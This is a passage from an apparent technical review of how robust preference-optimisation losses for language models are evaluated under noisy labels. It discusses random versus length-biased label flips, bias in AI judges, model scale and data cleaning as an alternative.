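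This is weaker evidence against robust losses than it appears. Li used each method's default settings and added no label errors, so the robust losses may have had little to correct. The test could also miss useful gains. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of about two points, a version needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significant, so one that led by 4.1 points did not.

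Li also found a software fault that made supposedly separate training runs identical, and warns that it probably affects other studies. The fault would make the variation between runs look smaller than it is.

### What the test designs leave out

Tests still usually substitute random label flips for real errors. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026), which concentrates its penalties on high-risk tokens, tested robustness by randomly flipping 20% of the labels. Its win rate fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO. Random flips are easy to add, and the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, but they cannot reproduce a shared bias.

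Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Learning Where It Matters* that the type of label flip can change which method performs better. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with labels flipped either at random or by length, to favour shorter answers. Dr. DPO ranked test pairs more accurately than DPO under random flips, but less accurately once the length-based flips reached 20%. This fits the earlier example of a strong length bias, where giving less weight to labels that contradicted the model meant giving less weight to correct ones.

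Their own method, GAPO, did best with both types. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop most. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. GAPO builds on SimPO and takes about twice as long per training step.

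*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips labels more often when the options are close, to imitate disagreement over ambiguous cases. This is more realistic than uniform flipping but an easier test, because errors on close pairs do little harm.

AI judges may share the bias under test. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, and a reward model judged most of the results in the two large comparisons. If both models favour long answers, a method that learns this bias will score higher for it. Claude's verdicts reduce the worry about one reward model's bias, but Claude could also favour long answers. Experiments with planted biases can avoid this problem by measuring the bias directly, as the CNRPO tests did with token counts.

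Almost all the tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters, apart from one of Dr. DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Llama. Rankings on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, with 39% accuracy, and the best at 7 billion, with 86%. (The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only a small set of added weights, but Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion.)

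Few tests combine several sources with errors that depend on content, although real datasets often have both. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with real annotators, but nobody knows which of those labels are wrong. Afzali and colleagues planted length and harmfulness biases together, but did not divide the labels among annotators. BA-DPO's test with simulated annotators came closer to combining the two, but a program could detect its planted bias exactly. A harder test would give several sources different flip rates and different degrees of length bias, without giving the methods this information.

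The two large comparisons also leave out cleaning the data first, the main alternative to a robust loss. Neither included the most dependable cleaning method in Yeh and Li's experiments, which removes pairs when most of six reward models disagree with the label. Nor did they include relabelling by AI models under human guidance, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Developers can therefore use these results to choose between losses, but not to decide whether using a robust loss is more worthwhile than getting more accurate labels.
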